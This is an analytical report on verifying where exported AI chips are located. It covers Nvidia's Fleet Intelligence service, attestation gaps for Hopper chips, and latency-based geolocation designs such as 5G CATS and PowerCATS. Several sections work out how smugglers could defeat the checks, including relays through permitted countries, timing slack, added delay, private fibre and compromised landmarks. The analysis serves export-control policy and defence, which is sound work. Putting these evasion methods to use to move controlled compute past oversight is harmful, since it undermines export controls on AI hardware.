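Attestation is separate from the telemetry. Once a day, or when the operator asks, the agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, signed with the chip's own key, and forwards them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and runs a firmware version Nvidia recognises. When an operator enrols a server, the agent also stores an address for fetching a nonce, a fresh number like the challenge a landmark sends. This suggests that an operator cannot pass the daily check by resubmitting old signed measurements.

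The launch post lists the three newest chip generations as supported, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added support for two older ones.

| Chip generation | Monitoring by the agent | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace (L40, L40S) | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes |
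| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The gap for Hopper chips matters because smugglers trade in them. Transformer cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. The limit seems to come from the service rather than the chips, because Hopper chips can sign evidence about themselves. *EnclaveX* measured the attestation of an H200, and the 2025 demonstration used H100s. Nvidia could presumably extend the daily check to Hopper by updating its software, but for now the service relies only on the agent's report to identify an H100.

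### How the service determines location

Nvidia's documentation treats location mainly as a way of organising servers. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators group machines into compute zones by location, such as a data centre, a state or a country. In later versions the agent manages the zones, but the operator can still supply the zone's name when enrolling a server. A zone name is therefore the operator's own description of where the machine is, and a verifier should give it no more weight than any other self-reported location.

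The release notes show that the service stores a location in a separate field. Version 1.9 renamed this field from "geoLocation" to "location" and made the same change for each compute zone. The notes do not explain where the value comes from. The public IP address is the only item in the agent's data list that indicates a place. The list includes no coordinates and no round-trip time to a known server. Version 1.5 added a measure of latency, or delay, between the agent and Nvidia's systems, but the notes describe it as a tool for finding performance problems.

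The claim that Nvidia uses a timing check comes from press reports. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes a combination of telemetry and communication delay. These reports are plausible because Nvidia has servers in many places and the agent already contacts Nvidia's systems regularly. Nvidia's statement of 30 November refers to verifying "identity and location" but gives no method.

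PC Guide adds that the estimate is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up the location associated with an internet address. That is usually enough to identify a country, but the comparison applies to ordinary customers, who aren't hiding where their chips are. A deceptive operator can fool IP geolocation with a proxy. A delay-based estimate is harder to fool only if Nvidia uses the delay to set a strict limit on the chip's distance, instead of estimating the distance from typical network delays.

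If the agent answers the timed request instead of the chip signing the reply, the delay locates only the server that runs the agent. Nvidia's launch post doesn't describe timing the signed evidence, and a full attestation is too slow to time usefully anyway. The service has no attestation on Hopper chips, so any location estimate for an H100 probably depends on trusting the operator's server.

### What an operator can prove

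An honest operator can use the service to build a good compliance record. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting. An auditor from BIS could check that nobody had edited the report since Nvidia issued it and compare the serial numbers with sales records. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the auditor would also have the results of the integrity checks.

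Nvidia's signature shows that Nvidia's system produced the report, but some of the entries come from a server that the operator controls. Entries have also been wrong without tampering. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that gave chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems duplicate serial numbers, which could have led an auditor to miscount them. To count a site's chips, an auditor should rely most on evidence signed by individual chips, then visit some sites to count the machines.

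More simply, a dishonest operator could choose not to install the agent, or enrol only the servers it is happy for others to see. It could also withdraw an enrolled server, using a command in the *Usage* guide that deletes the server's credentials and stops it sending data. Operators need such a command when they retire a machine or switch systems, so a withdrawal is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

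The service keeps a record of machines that leave. Its dashboard shows when each machine was last seen and what share of the fleet has been online over the previous ten days. Since version 1.7, operators have been able to let the service remove machines that have been offline for some time, but it logs the removals and still lists those machines in inventory reports. An operator that enrols a thousand chips and then loses contact with two hundred will have to explain the difference if anyone asks to see the reports. A chip that never joined has no such history, and its absence shows up only if someone compares the service's records with sales records. Even then, the absence means little with about 100,000 chips enrolled, because far too many legitimate chips are still missing too.

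### The requirement for neoclouds abroad

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November 2026 that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers that didn't want this status could still decline to register. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it "will require" the service for non-US neoclouds so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, cites Bloomberg's view that Nvidia's wider compliance overhaul is a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls.

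The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether American companies could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott's question also applies to Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia runs the service itself, whereas CSET recommended an independent operator.

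Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not announced when neoclouds must comply with the requirement, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. The list of covered chips is especially important because of the attestation gap, since a neocloud with only H100s could comply fully and still have no chip-signed evidence in its reports.

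Nvidia's strongest means of enforcement is probably to refuse further sales to a neocloud that will not install the agent or whose servers drop out of the reports. This gives a growing company that needs new chips every year a good reason to cooperate, but a company set up to make a single large purchase has much less to lose once the chips arrive. Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which would let it check on companies that send no data.

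The requirement also does not cover American companies with data centres abroad or foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor, in a country such as Malaysia, that imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and then disappears. He said some shipments contain as many as 10,000 chips. A distributor that never rents out computing power is not a neocloud, so a covert program could keep using this route without coming under the requirement. If the program instead bought through a front company posing as a neocloud, the front would have to keep a convincing set of servers enrolled for as long as it wanted to stay a customer.

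Commerce could close part of this gap through its licences. According to Martin, the rules it issued in November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers win approval. If BIS made the promise a condition of each licence, the service would reach distributors and private data centres as well as neoclouds, and BIS could treat a missing chip as a possible breach.

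Of the problems Scott listed at the hearing, Fleet Intelligence helps least with remote access, where Chinese developers rent chips that are legally located in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Nvidia is applying Commerce's new remote-access rules worldwide to address this, but a correct location report would not reveal that a customer was breaking them. The service is better suited to finding chips that someone has moved, if the location estimate is sound. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports CSET's figure that a ping-based check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. It also reports a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one.

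## A relay through a permitted country

A covert program can make a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one by relaying its messages through the permitted country. Suppose a company registers its chips at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but runs them in Shenzhen, China. The landmark sends its challenge to the registered address in Malaysia. Equipment there forwards it over a private line to Shenzhen, where the chip signs a reply that returns by the same route. The signature is genuine, and the messages enter and leave the internet in Malaysia, as they would if the chip were there. The only sign of the deception in the exchange is the time it takes.

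### Why a relay takes longer

The Malaysian site can't answer the challenge by itself, because the number is new each time and only the chip holds the key that signs the reply. Every challenge therefore has to travel to Shenzhen and back. The two cities are about 2,540 km apart in a straight line, so at fibre speed the relay adds at least 25.4 milliseconds to the round-trip time. A radio or laser link at the speed of light in a vacuum would still add about 17 milliseconds.

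A relay can't be quicker than a direct reply from Shenzhen, since the path through Kuala Lumpur is at least as long. But it gives the chip a Malaysian internet address and a plausible route. If the private line is dark fibre, the relay also avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet.

That last advantage can be large. In the timings that IAPS used, a round trip between Osaka and Shanghai took 48.48 milliseconds over the public internet. Light in a perfectly straight fibre would make the same round trip in about 13.6 milliseconds. A good private line could therefore fool a verifier who accepts any reply under 30 milliseconds because past replies from China took more than 40. Research on locating machines by delay mostly assumes that nobody has such a line, and IAPS found no published calculation of how much time one would save. IAPS doesn't expect a determined adversary to have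 trouble leasing one. O'Gara and colleagues also worry more about replies that arrive too quickly than about slow ones.

### How much distance the slack can hide

A relay therefore survives only if the verifier accepts replies slower than an honest chip needs. Rajaraman and colleagues turn this into a formula. Call the time limit *T* and the fastest honest reply *T*<sub>min</sub>. A relay of *d* kilometres adds 2*d*/*c*<sub>f</sub> to the round trip, where *c*<sub>f</sub> is the speed of light in fibre. The relayed reply passes if

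*T*<sub>min</sub> + 2*d*/*c*<sub>f</sub> ≤ *T*

Solving for *d* gives the longest relay that the slack can hide:

hideable distance = ½ × fibre speed × timing slack

Each millisecond of slack allows 100 km of distance, so the relay to Shenzhen needs at least 25.4 milliseconds, and rather more in practice because cables don't run in straight lines.

Whether the verifier has to allow that much depends largely on where the landmark is. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip times at fibre speed, to the nearest millisecond, for three landmark locations.

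| Landmark | Honest chip in Kuala Lumpur | Chip in Shenzhen, answering directly | Chip in Shenzhen, relayed through Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | under 1 ms | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Singapore | 3 ms | 26 ms | 28 ms |
| Osaka | 49 ms | 25 ms | 75 ms |

A verifier with a landmark in Kuala Lumpur can set a generous time limit and still rule out China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,880 km away, so even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would take more than 12 milliseconds to get there and back. An honest chip in Kuala Lumpur should easily reply within 12 milliseconds. When Alpay and Alpay timed a rented server, the nearest measurement point received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

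A 12-millisecond limit still leaves about 11 milliseconds of slack, enough to hide a relay of about 1,100 km. The chip could be in Ho Chi Minh City, roughly 1,000 km away, and pass. An exclusion test aimed at China would not catch that transfer.

The Osaka landmark can't show whether this chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. A round trip between Osaka and Kuala Lumpur takes at least 49 milliseconds, and a chip in Shenzhen can answer in half that time. Any limit loose enough for an honest chip in Kuala Lumpur therefore also admits the smuggled one, which doesn't need a relay and can wait before answering. The permitted site needs a landmark much closer to it than any forbidden territory is.

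### Slack on a simulated 5G network

The verifier has to set the limit above nearly all honest replies, so the slack depends on how much their timing varies. In an ordinary internet check, each reply passes through the server's operating system, drivers and network card and then a series of routers, all of which add unpredictable delay. In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University proposed a design called 5G CATS to avoid most of this delay. It puts a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier instead of the chip's owner, and the cell's base station would serve as the landmark.

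They simulated the timing on two kinds of network. On default 5G, which most public cells offer, a device in their configuration can send once every 10 milliseconds. On the low-latency profile, based on a service that 5G standards define for uses such as remote surgery, it can send every 1.25 milliseconds. They simulated 20 cells for each network and ran 1,000 checks in each cell. They set the time limit at the 99.9th percentile of honest replies, so one honest reply in a thousand arrives too late.

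| | Default 5G | Low-latency profile |
|---|---|---|
| Median honest round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest honest round trip | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Timing slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable distance from the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which the verifier rejected every check | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The last row comes from a separate test that added relays of up to 2,500 km and ran another 20,000 checks at each length. On the low-latency profile, the verifier rejected 1% of checks at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km. On default 5G, it rejected 0.4% at 1,000 km and 51% at 1,500 km.

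For default 5G, the formula gives almost twice the distance at which every relay failed. It assumes that each relayed reply starts out as fast as the fastest honest one, and on default 5G that fastest time comes from two unusually quick replies out of 20,000. A typical reply takes about 40 milliseconds, which leaves 16 milliseconds before the limit, so a relay of about 1,600 km should fail roughly half its checks. This is close to what the simulation found. The formula is better read as the smuggler's best case on a single check.

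Default 5G also hides relays because replies have to wait for a sending slot, and a reply that a relay has delayed by a few milliseconds often still goes out in the same slot. A 750 km relay should add 7.5 milliseconds, but in the simulation it added less than 1 millisecond to the median. On the low-latency profile, slots come so often that the measured delay closely followed the length of the relay.

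Both networks would detect the relay from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen because it is longer than 2,000 km. Shorter relays are harder to detect. Bangkok is about 1,275 km from Kunming, in south-west China, and default 5G would probably fail to detect a relay between them in many of the checks. Even the low-latency profile would have trouble detecting relays from a permitted city like Gdańsk, which is within a hundred kilometres or so of forbidden territory.

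#### Many checks instead of one

A relay has to pass repeated checks, and the verifier can count the failures. Rajaraman and colleagues propose flagging any chip that misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. They applied this rule to simulated timings for 20 relayed chips at each distance. On the low-latency profile, it flagged 14 chips at 50 km, all 20 at 100 km after a median of 374 checks, and all 20 at 300 km within nine checks. Repeated checking therefore reduces a smuggler's safe distance to well below the 260 km in the formula. It would help much less on default 5G, where a chip at the end of a 1,000 km relay misses about four checks in a thousand, too few to be flagged.

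A longer distance between the verifier and the cell barely weakens the check if the verifier knows that distance. Adding 1,000 km of fibre between them raised the time limit from 5.72 to 15.95 milliseconds, but the slack only from 2.60 to 2.62 milliseconds. The carrier's settings matter far more. Lengthening the transmission slots from a quarter of a millisecond to one millisecond increased the maximum hidden distance from 260 km to 973 km, and neither the chip nor the verifier can compensate for that. A regulator would therefore need to check how each carrier had configured its cell.

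#### What the simulation leaves out

All these figures describe a single chip 300 metres from a base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real cell might serve thousands of chips. The simulator omits two features of the low-latency service that should speed up replies, but its idealised radio conditions make simulated replies faster than they would be in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues do not claim that their results are an upper or lower bound for a real cell. They also assume that the verifier already knows the right time limit for each cell, and leave open how to measure it without interference from the chip's owner.

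The design needs new hardware, so it can't help with chips already in use, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would not require it. The formula still applies to a check over the ordinary internet, but the simulation doesn't estimate the slack for that case, so someone would have to measure it on real chips.

### Timing over the power line

PowerCATS, a 2026 design by Heinrich-Barna, Chen and colleagues, sends the challenge through the data centre's power line instead of a radio network. A lock on the chip stops it from working after a failed check. 5G CATS borrows PowerCATS's message protocol and much of its security design, and two people worked on both.

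Power lines are a poor medium for precise timing. Rajaraman and colleagues cite bursts of noise and electrical changes whenever equipment on the line switches on or off. The published PowerCATS curves show a one-way delay of 5.3 to 7.1 milliseconds even at zero distance. Doubling that delay gives a round trip of 10.6 to 14.2 milliseconds, roughly twice the time limit for 5G CATS.

Rajaraman and colleagues also compared how far a verifier can be from an honest chip and still distinguish it from a chip 3,000 km away that replies at the speed of light in a vacuum. They put the maximum distance at 1,410 km for 5G CATS and between 291 and 619 km for PowerCATS. Default 5G fails at any distance because its 56.40-millisecond limit is longer than the 20 milliseconds the distant chip needs to reply.

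This comparison is rough because the PowerCATS delays come from a formula, while the 5G CATS delays come from a simulation that includes scheduling. The formula assumes no queues and a fixed error rate, and the PowerCATS paper lists both assumptions as open problems. PowerCATS has no published distribution of honest reply times and no relay test, so nobody can calculate its timing slack or say how long a relay it would miss.

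### Adding delay

A chip's owner can also delay its replies. In 2010 Gill, Ganjali and colleagues studied this tactic in *Dude, where's that IP?* as a threat to internet services that need to know where a machine is. They were concerned about viewers evading regional limits on online video, and cloud companies breaching contracts by moving customers' work to cheaper countries.

The experiment used 50 machines at known places, most of them in North America. Each machine took a turn as the target, with the other 49 as landmarks. The simulated cheat knew where all the landmarks were and delayed the reply to each by a different amount, to make the target appear to be somewhere else. The experiment tried 50 false locations for each target, for a total of 2,500 attempts.

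The trick was not very accurate. Within North America, the estimate typically landed 1,143 km from the intended location, and longer moves missed by more. Attempts to make a target appear outside North America missed by at least 4,947 km. The added delay also enlarged the circles around the landmarks, and so the area where they overlapped, which made the verifier's result less precise. Rejecting every result that covered more than a million square kilometres, about the size of Texas and California together, would have caught 64% of the attempts.

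Short moves were much harder to detect. The rule failed to catch 74% of attempts to move a target less than 1,000 km, which is the figure IAPS cites. A cheater who knew exactly how the landmarks converted delay into distance missed the intended location by a median of only 671 km, but had to add more delay, and the verifier would have discarded 83% of the results.

Gill and colleagues also explain why landmarks should be inside the permitted region. Added delay can make a machine look farther from a landmark but never closer. A machine in Europe can't appear to be in North America if the landmarks are there, because its replies would have to arrive sooner than they do. A chip in Shenzhen likewise can't look close to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur by delaying its replies.

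Their cheat could not speed up replies, which dark fibre makes partly possible. According to IAPS, unusually quick replies to all the landmarks shrink all the circles, and when the landmarks are unevenly spread, the estimate is likely to shift towards where most of them are. The false position then also looks more certain. This affects only calibrated estimates, not a limit based on the speed of light.

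### The price of a hard limit

The hard time limit that IAPS suggests makes added delay useless to a smuggler, but honest owners' slow replies fail too.

In the IAPS example, the round trip between Osaka and a chip that was actually in Tokyo took slightly too long to rule out Shanghai. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, it had to take less than about 9.1 milliseconds, and it took 9.33.

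In the 5G simulation, the verifier set the failure rate for honest chips at one in a thousand. If a regulator checked 100,000 chips once a day at that rate, about 100 honest ones would fail daily. Rajaraman and colleagues tested a rule that permanently disables a chip after one failure, as in PowerCATS. Within 1,000 checks, it would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips on the low-latency profile and nine of 20 on default 5G. They therefore replaced the rule with short renewable permits to run, which lapse after a failure and return after the next success.

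The nine-in-a-thousand rule cuts false alarms to about one in a million for each run of 1,000 checks, if honest failures are independent. In the simulation they showed no sign of clustering, though Rajaraman and colleagues caution that 20 runs are too few to establish a real false-alarm rate. On the public internet, failures probably would cluster, because a chip on a roundabout route stays on it until the network operator changes something, and it could fail every check for months. The rule doesn't help that chip's owner, who would need a closer landmark or a better connection. The verifier could loosen the limit instead, but smugglers could use the extra slack too.

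### An audit of commercial proxies

The best field evidence that timing catches false location claims comes from virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's internet traffic through a server elsewhere. Zachary Weinberg, a graduate researcher, was using VPN servers to see which websites different countries block. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he tried to open a gambling site through a server that its provider said was in Saudi Arabia, but the expected notice of a ban didn't appear because the server was in a German data centre.

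Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, measured delays for 2,269 servers belonging to seven VPN providers. The providers claimed locations in 222 countries and territories, and one listed servers in North Korea, Vatican City and all but seven of the world's other sovereign states. About 90% of the servers ignored ordinary pings, so the team timed connections through each server to landmarks around the world, then subtracted the time for the leg between their own computer in Frankfurt and the server.

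| Provider's claim about the country | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credible: the possible area lies entirely within the claimed country | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain: the area covers the claimed country and others | 642 | 28% |
| False: the area does not touch the claimed country | 638 | 28% |

Of the 638 servers with false claims, 401 were not on the claimed continent. Many of the servers were in countries with cheap and reliable hosting, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands. The counts also rely on lists of known data centres and network records, which the team used to settle the question for 353 servers where timing alone was inconclusive. In one case, the timing was consistent with an area covering parts of Chile and Argentina, but the only data centres in that area were in Chile.

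The audit shows that timing can expose false locations at scale, even when operators block the usual measurements. But the providers mostly needed to fool databases that match internet addresses to countries, and probably didn't expect anyone to time their servers, so they had no reason to pay for private fibre. The audit also left 28% of cases uncertain, and a regulator enforcing a hard time limit would have to treat many such results as failures.

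The team's method would be a poor choice against a relay. It relied on calibration, and one landmark's calibrated speed was 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fibre. A chip in Shenzhen on a straight private line to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would reply in 25.4 milliseconds, or 12.7 each way. At the calibrated speed, that puts the chip at most about 1,190 km away, which wrongly rules out China. Even if the cable were a third longer than the straight line, the calculated limit would be under 1,600 km, still short of Hainan. At true fibre speed, the 25.4-millisecond reply gives a limit of 2,540 km, and the chip correctly fails the check.

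### What a relay leaves behind

Even a relay that fits inside the slack leaves traces in the network. IAPS suggests checking the route packets take, internet providers' logs and records from the exchange points where networks meet. O'Gara and colleagues add that chip users could name their internet provider, so a verifier could compare the provider's records with the measured path. They would use this evidence only to support the timing measurements.

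Some of this evidence is easy to forge. Gill and colleagues found that methods that also map the routers on a path did worse against a capable adversary than methods using delay alone, because they gave the adversary more to falsify. Someone who controls a large network with at least three widely separated entry points could, in theory, invent routers inside it and make a machine appear to be anywhere. The invented paths tend to look oddly roundabout, which a verifier could notice. Still, records from companies the program doesn't control are stronger evidence than data from its own network, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a colluding internet provider would make the deception easier.

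The physical evidence is harder to arrange. The registered site in Kuala Lumpur has to exist and stay connected, but the chips are not there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous timing checks, occasional remote inspections, and site visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. They also propose asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice. A program running its chips in Shenzhen would then have to take those chips out of service and bring them across at least one border before the deadline, or explain why it could not produce them.

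## Gdańsk and Kaliningrad, a permitted site close to a forbidden one

A relay is easiest to hide when it is short. IAPS gives the example of a Russian company that runs a chip in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast between Poland and Lithuania, and makes it appear to be in the Polish port of Gdańsk, about 100 km away. The company has to hide only 1 millisecond of delay, compared with 25 milliseconds for a relay from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen.

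### A detour of one millisecond

Light takes half a millisecond to travel 100 km through fibre, so the detour to Kaliningrad and back adds 1 millisecond to the round trip. Over a radio or laser link it would add about 0.67 milliseconds. The relay can pass if the verifier allows 1 millisecond of timing slack.

Honest replies vary by much more than one millisecond. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* cites a typical round trip of 10 milliseconds between Microsoft's cloud regions in Seoul and Busan, South Korea, which are about 325 km apart. A round trip over straight fibre would take 3.3 milliseconds, so detours and equipment add nearly 7. A verifier who saw one extra millisecond on a round trip to Gdańsk would therefore have no reason to suspect that the chip was in Kaliningrad.

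Checking over a longer period helps the verifier, however, because a relay adds its millisecond to every reply, while congestion comes and goes. Rajaraman and colleagues typically needed 374 checks to flag a 100 km relay on low-latency 5G, which would take about a year at one check a day or 16 days at one an hour.

Reply times over the public internet are a much less steady reference, because a network operator in Poland could add a millisecond for months by changing a route. IAPS suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time as a sign that someone has moved it. This works only if the chip spent some time in Gdańsk, because a chip that went straight to Kaliningrad would have had the extra millisecond since its first check.

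The LessWrong post proposes sending two messages from the landmark to cancel out ordinary delays. The first is a plain ping to the chip's registered internet address, and the second is a challenge that the chip must sign. Both cross the same network to Gdańsk, so subtracting the ping's time from the challenge's leaves the signing time plus any extra journey beyond Gdańsk. The post assumes that signing takes under a millisecond or a constant time. If it takes only the 10 microseconds that Rajaraman and colleagues allow, the relay's extra millisecond would still be detectable. But the program controls the equipment at the registered address and could also delay its replies to plain pings. The post acknowledges this weakness and suggests comparing these pings with pings to other addresses on the same network, which the program may not control.

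### When a landmark covers a place

Whether timing can protect a place depends on how far it is from forbidden territory and how tight a limit the landmark can set. IAPS counts a location *L* as "in-coverage" if

min ‖*L* − *R*‖ > *D*

where *R* is a restricted location and *D* is the farthest the chip can be from the landmark, given its reply time. The left-hand side is the distance from *L* to the nearest restricted location. IAPS leaves open whether *L* is the landmark's location or the chip's, and the difference matters when they are far apart.

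The condition is exact if *L* is the landmark, because the circle of radius *D* is centred on the landmark. Using the chip's registered site instead can give the wrong answer. In the Tokyo example, the vacuum-speed limit was about 1,400 km from Osaka. Tokyo is about 1,760 km from Shanghai, so measuring from Tokyo would seem to rule Shanghai out, but the circle around Osaka includes Shanghai.

The table applies the condition to four pairs of places. IAPS gives the first three distances but names only the countries for the last pair, Canada and South Africa. The three values of *D* come from Alpay and Alpay's fibre-speed measurements: 79 km from the nearest measurement point to a server in Sofia, 298 km where the nearest reliable point was farther away, and 3,168 km using only distant landmarks. The table assumes that a landmark in the registered city achieves the same limit.

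| Registered place and true place | Distance | Extra round trip in fibre | True place excluded if *D* is 79 km? | If *D* is 298 km? | If *D* is 3,168 km? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | Yes | Barely | No |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toronto and Johannesburg | 13,300 km | 133 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

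Even the "yes" for Gdańsk is doubtful. The nearest Russian territory, on a sandy spit shared by Poland and Russia, is only about 65 km from the city. To rule it out, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within 0.65 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 0.43 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest point in the Sofia measurements got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km at fibre speed. The same result in Gdańsk would exclude the city of Kaliningrad but not all of Russia. At vacuum speed, the limit rises to about 118 km, which no longer excludes Kaliningrad.

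Seoul and Qingdao, on China's east coast, are far enough apart for the check to work, provided the landmark is in Seoul. The nearest part of China is about 390 km from Seoul, which gives a time limit of 3.9 milliseconds at fibre speed or 2.6 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A landmark in Busan would not work, because a chip in Qingdao, about 790 km away, could answer over a straight private line in 7.9 milliseconds, sooner than the 10 milliseconds typical of honest traffic from Seoul. North Korea's border is only 38 km from Seoul, and no realistic time limit would rule out a chip there. The verifier would have to rely on the country's poor internet connections, as IAPS does in the Tokyo example.

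Singapore and Kuala Lumpur pose a different problem because the United States embargoes neither Singapore nor Malaysia. An exclusion test for China does not need to distinguish the two cities, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would not require it to. The distinction matters only if the verifier wants to confirm that a chip is at its registered site.

A verifier can easily tell Toronto from Johannesburg. With a landmark in Toronto, it could allow 100 milliseconds for a reply and still exclude Johannesburg, because a signal in fibre takes longer than that to get there and back. A covert program could add delay so that a looser check accepts either place, but IAPS considers an estimate covering both Canada and South Africa "highly suspicious and noticeable". For a chip in Kaliningrad, widening the estimate by only a few hundred kilometres makes Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Sweden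 all plausible, and legitimate chips on slow lines produce estimates just as wide. A time limit strict enough to exclude Russia would reject the Kaliningrad chip, but also many legitimate ones in Gdańsk.

### How many landmarks, and where

Most of the world is far from any restricted country and needs few landmarks. The 2024 IAPS estimate of several dozen landmarks relies on this, and also assumes that the verifier runs only the exclusion test. IAPS based the figure on initial investigations and did not publish a map showing that every site would be covered.

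Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers near major data centres. It doesn't explain the increase, but a later IAPS memo on implementation suggests that the reason may be a more ambitious accuracy target. The memo cites an experiment that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and it cites similar precision in the United States with 450. The American figure comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), a protocol designed to locate machines by delay even if some landmarks send false readings.

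Those two regions alone would use 530 landmarks, without covering Asia. AI Frontiers says fewer than 500 could give good accuracy globally, but that is hard to reconcile with matching the two regions' precision everywhere unless later networks use landmarks more efficiently. The IAPS memo cites continuing research on reducing the number. AI Frontiers also says a network concentrated around countries of concern could be smaller and cheaper. That seems the better plan for export controls, which don't require knowing which American city a chip is in.

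Neither count shows whether delay measurements can distinguish Gdańsk from Kaliningrad. The European experiment's median error was 100 km, roughly the distance between the two cities, and half its errors were larger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the precision of timing checks as typically country-level, and O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in and around export-controlled countries as an open research question. A border city needs landmarks nearby, even if the worldwide network is large.

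In the LessWrong post's example, the verifier assumes that a cheater's messages travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. It allows 6 milliseconds for the round trip, which excludes a place 900 km from the landmark. If honest messages take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre of the round trip, six times as long as in straight fibre, the chip must be within 100 km of the landmark. The forbidden place therefore has to be at least nine times as far from the landmark as the chip is. Russian territory is 65 km from Gdańsk, so the landmark would have to be within about 7 km of a chip there. A faster connection would allow a more distant landmark, but it would still have to be near Gdańsk.

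Several other cities have the same problem. Vilnius is about 30 km from Belarus, which is also under a US arms embargo, and Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast. The IAPS memo recommends particularly dense landmark coverage around Taiwan and South Korea, as well as landmarks in countries that import large numbers of chips. It recommends placing landmarks in data centres connected directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a long private network between the landmark and the provider adds delay that a smuggler can use.

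### Landmarks within an adversary's reach

Dense landmarks near borders make a short relay harder to hide, but they also give an adversary more servers to attack, some close to its own territory. Someone who controls a landmark can make it report any reply time, without a relay or a private line. IAPS notes that compromising a landmark may be more reliable than manipulating the network, since congestion would not interfere. Its main concern is landmarks inside China, where the military could get physical access. Landmarks in Gdańsk or Seoul would be safer because the local authorities would not be helping the attacker, though a foreign intelligence service could still gain access to them.

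Jiang and colleagues (2021) used false readings from a third of the landmarks to shift the location estimate by about 700 km. That is seven times the distance between Gdańsk and Kaliningrad and a little more than the distance between Seoul and Qingdao, but far too little to make a chip in South Africa appear to be in Canada.

The 700 km figure applies to an estimate that combines many landmarks. An exclusion test can be easier to defeat, because one quick reply to one landmark is enough to clear a chip. If Gdańsk had a single landmark and a covert program controlled it, every chip in Kaliningrad could pass. Requiring several landmarks to agree would help only if the others were close enough for their timings to distinguish the two cities. Warsaw, for instance, is about 280 km from both, so timings from there look the same for either city.

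The extra landmarks must therefore also be in Gdańsk, in different buildings and under different operators, so that an attacker would have to capture more than one. IAPS says this approach needs several sites in each city of interest, not just "a data center or two", and expects it to raise costs significantly. Alpay and Alpay could discard an impossible reading because the other 168 measurement points contradicted it. In a border city with three landmarks, a program that captured two could outvote the third.

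Other defences protect the landmarks. The 2024 IAPS report recommends servers that can run only the landmark program, kept in locked cages. The later memo proposes that landmarks sign their distance estimates and prove cryptographically that their software is unchanged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests using its own tamper-resistant devices as landmarks. These measures make tampering harder, but an attacker could still make honest chips fail by slightly delaying traffic to an honest landmark. The verifier might then loosen the time limit for the whole city, which would help the smuggler.

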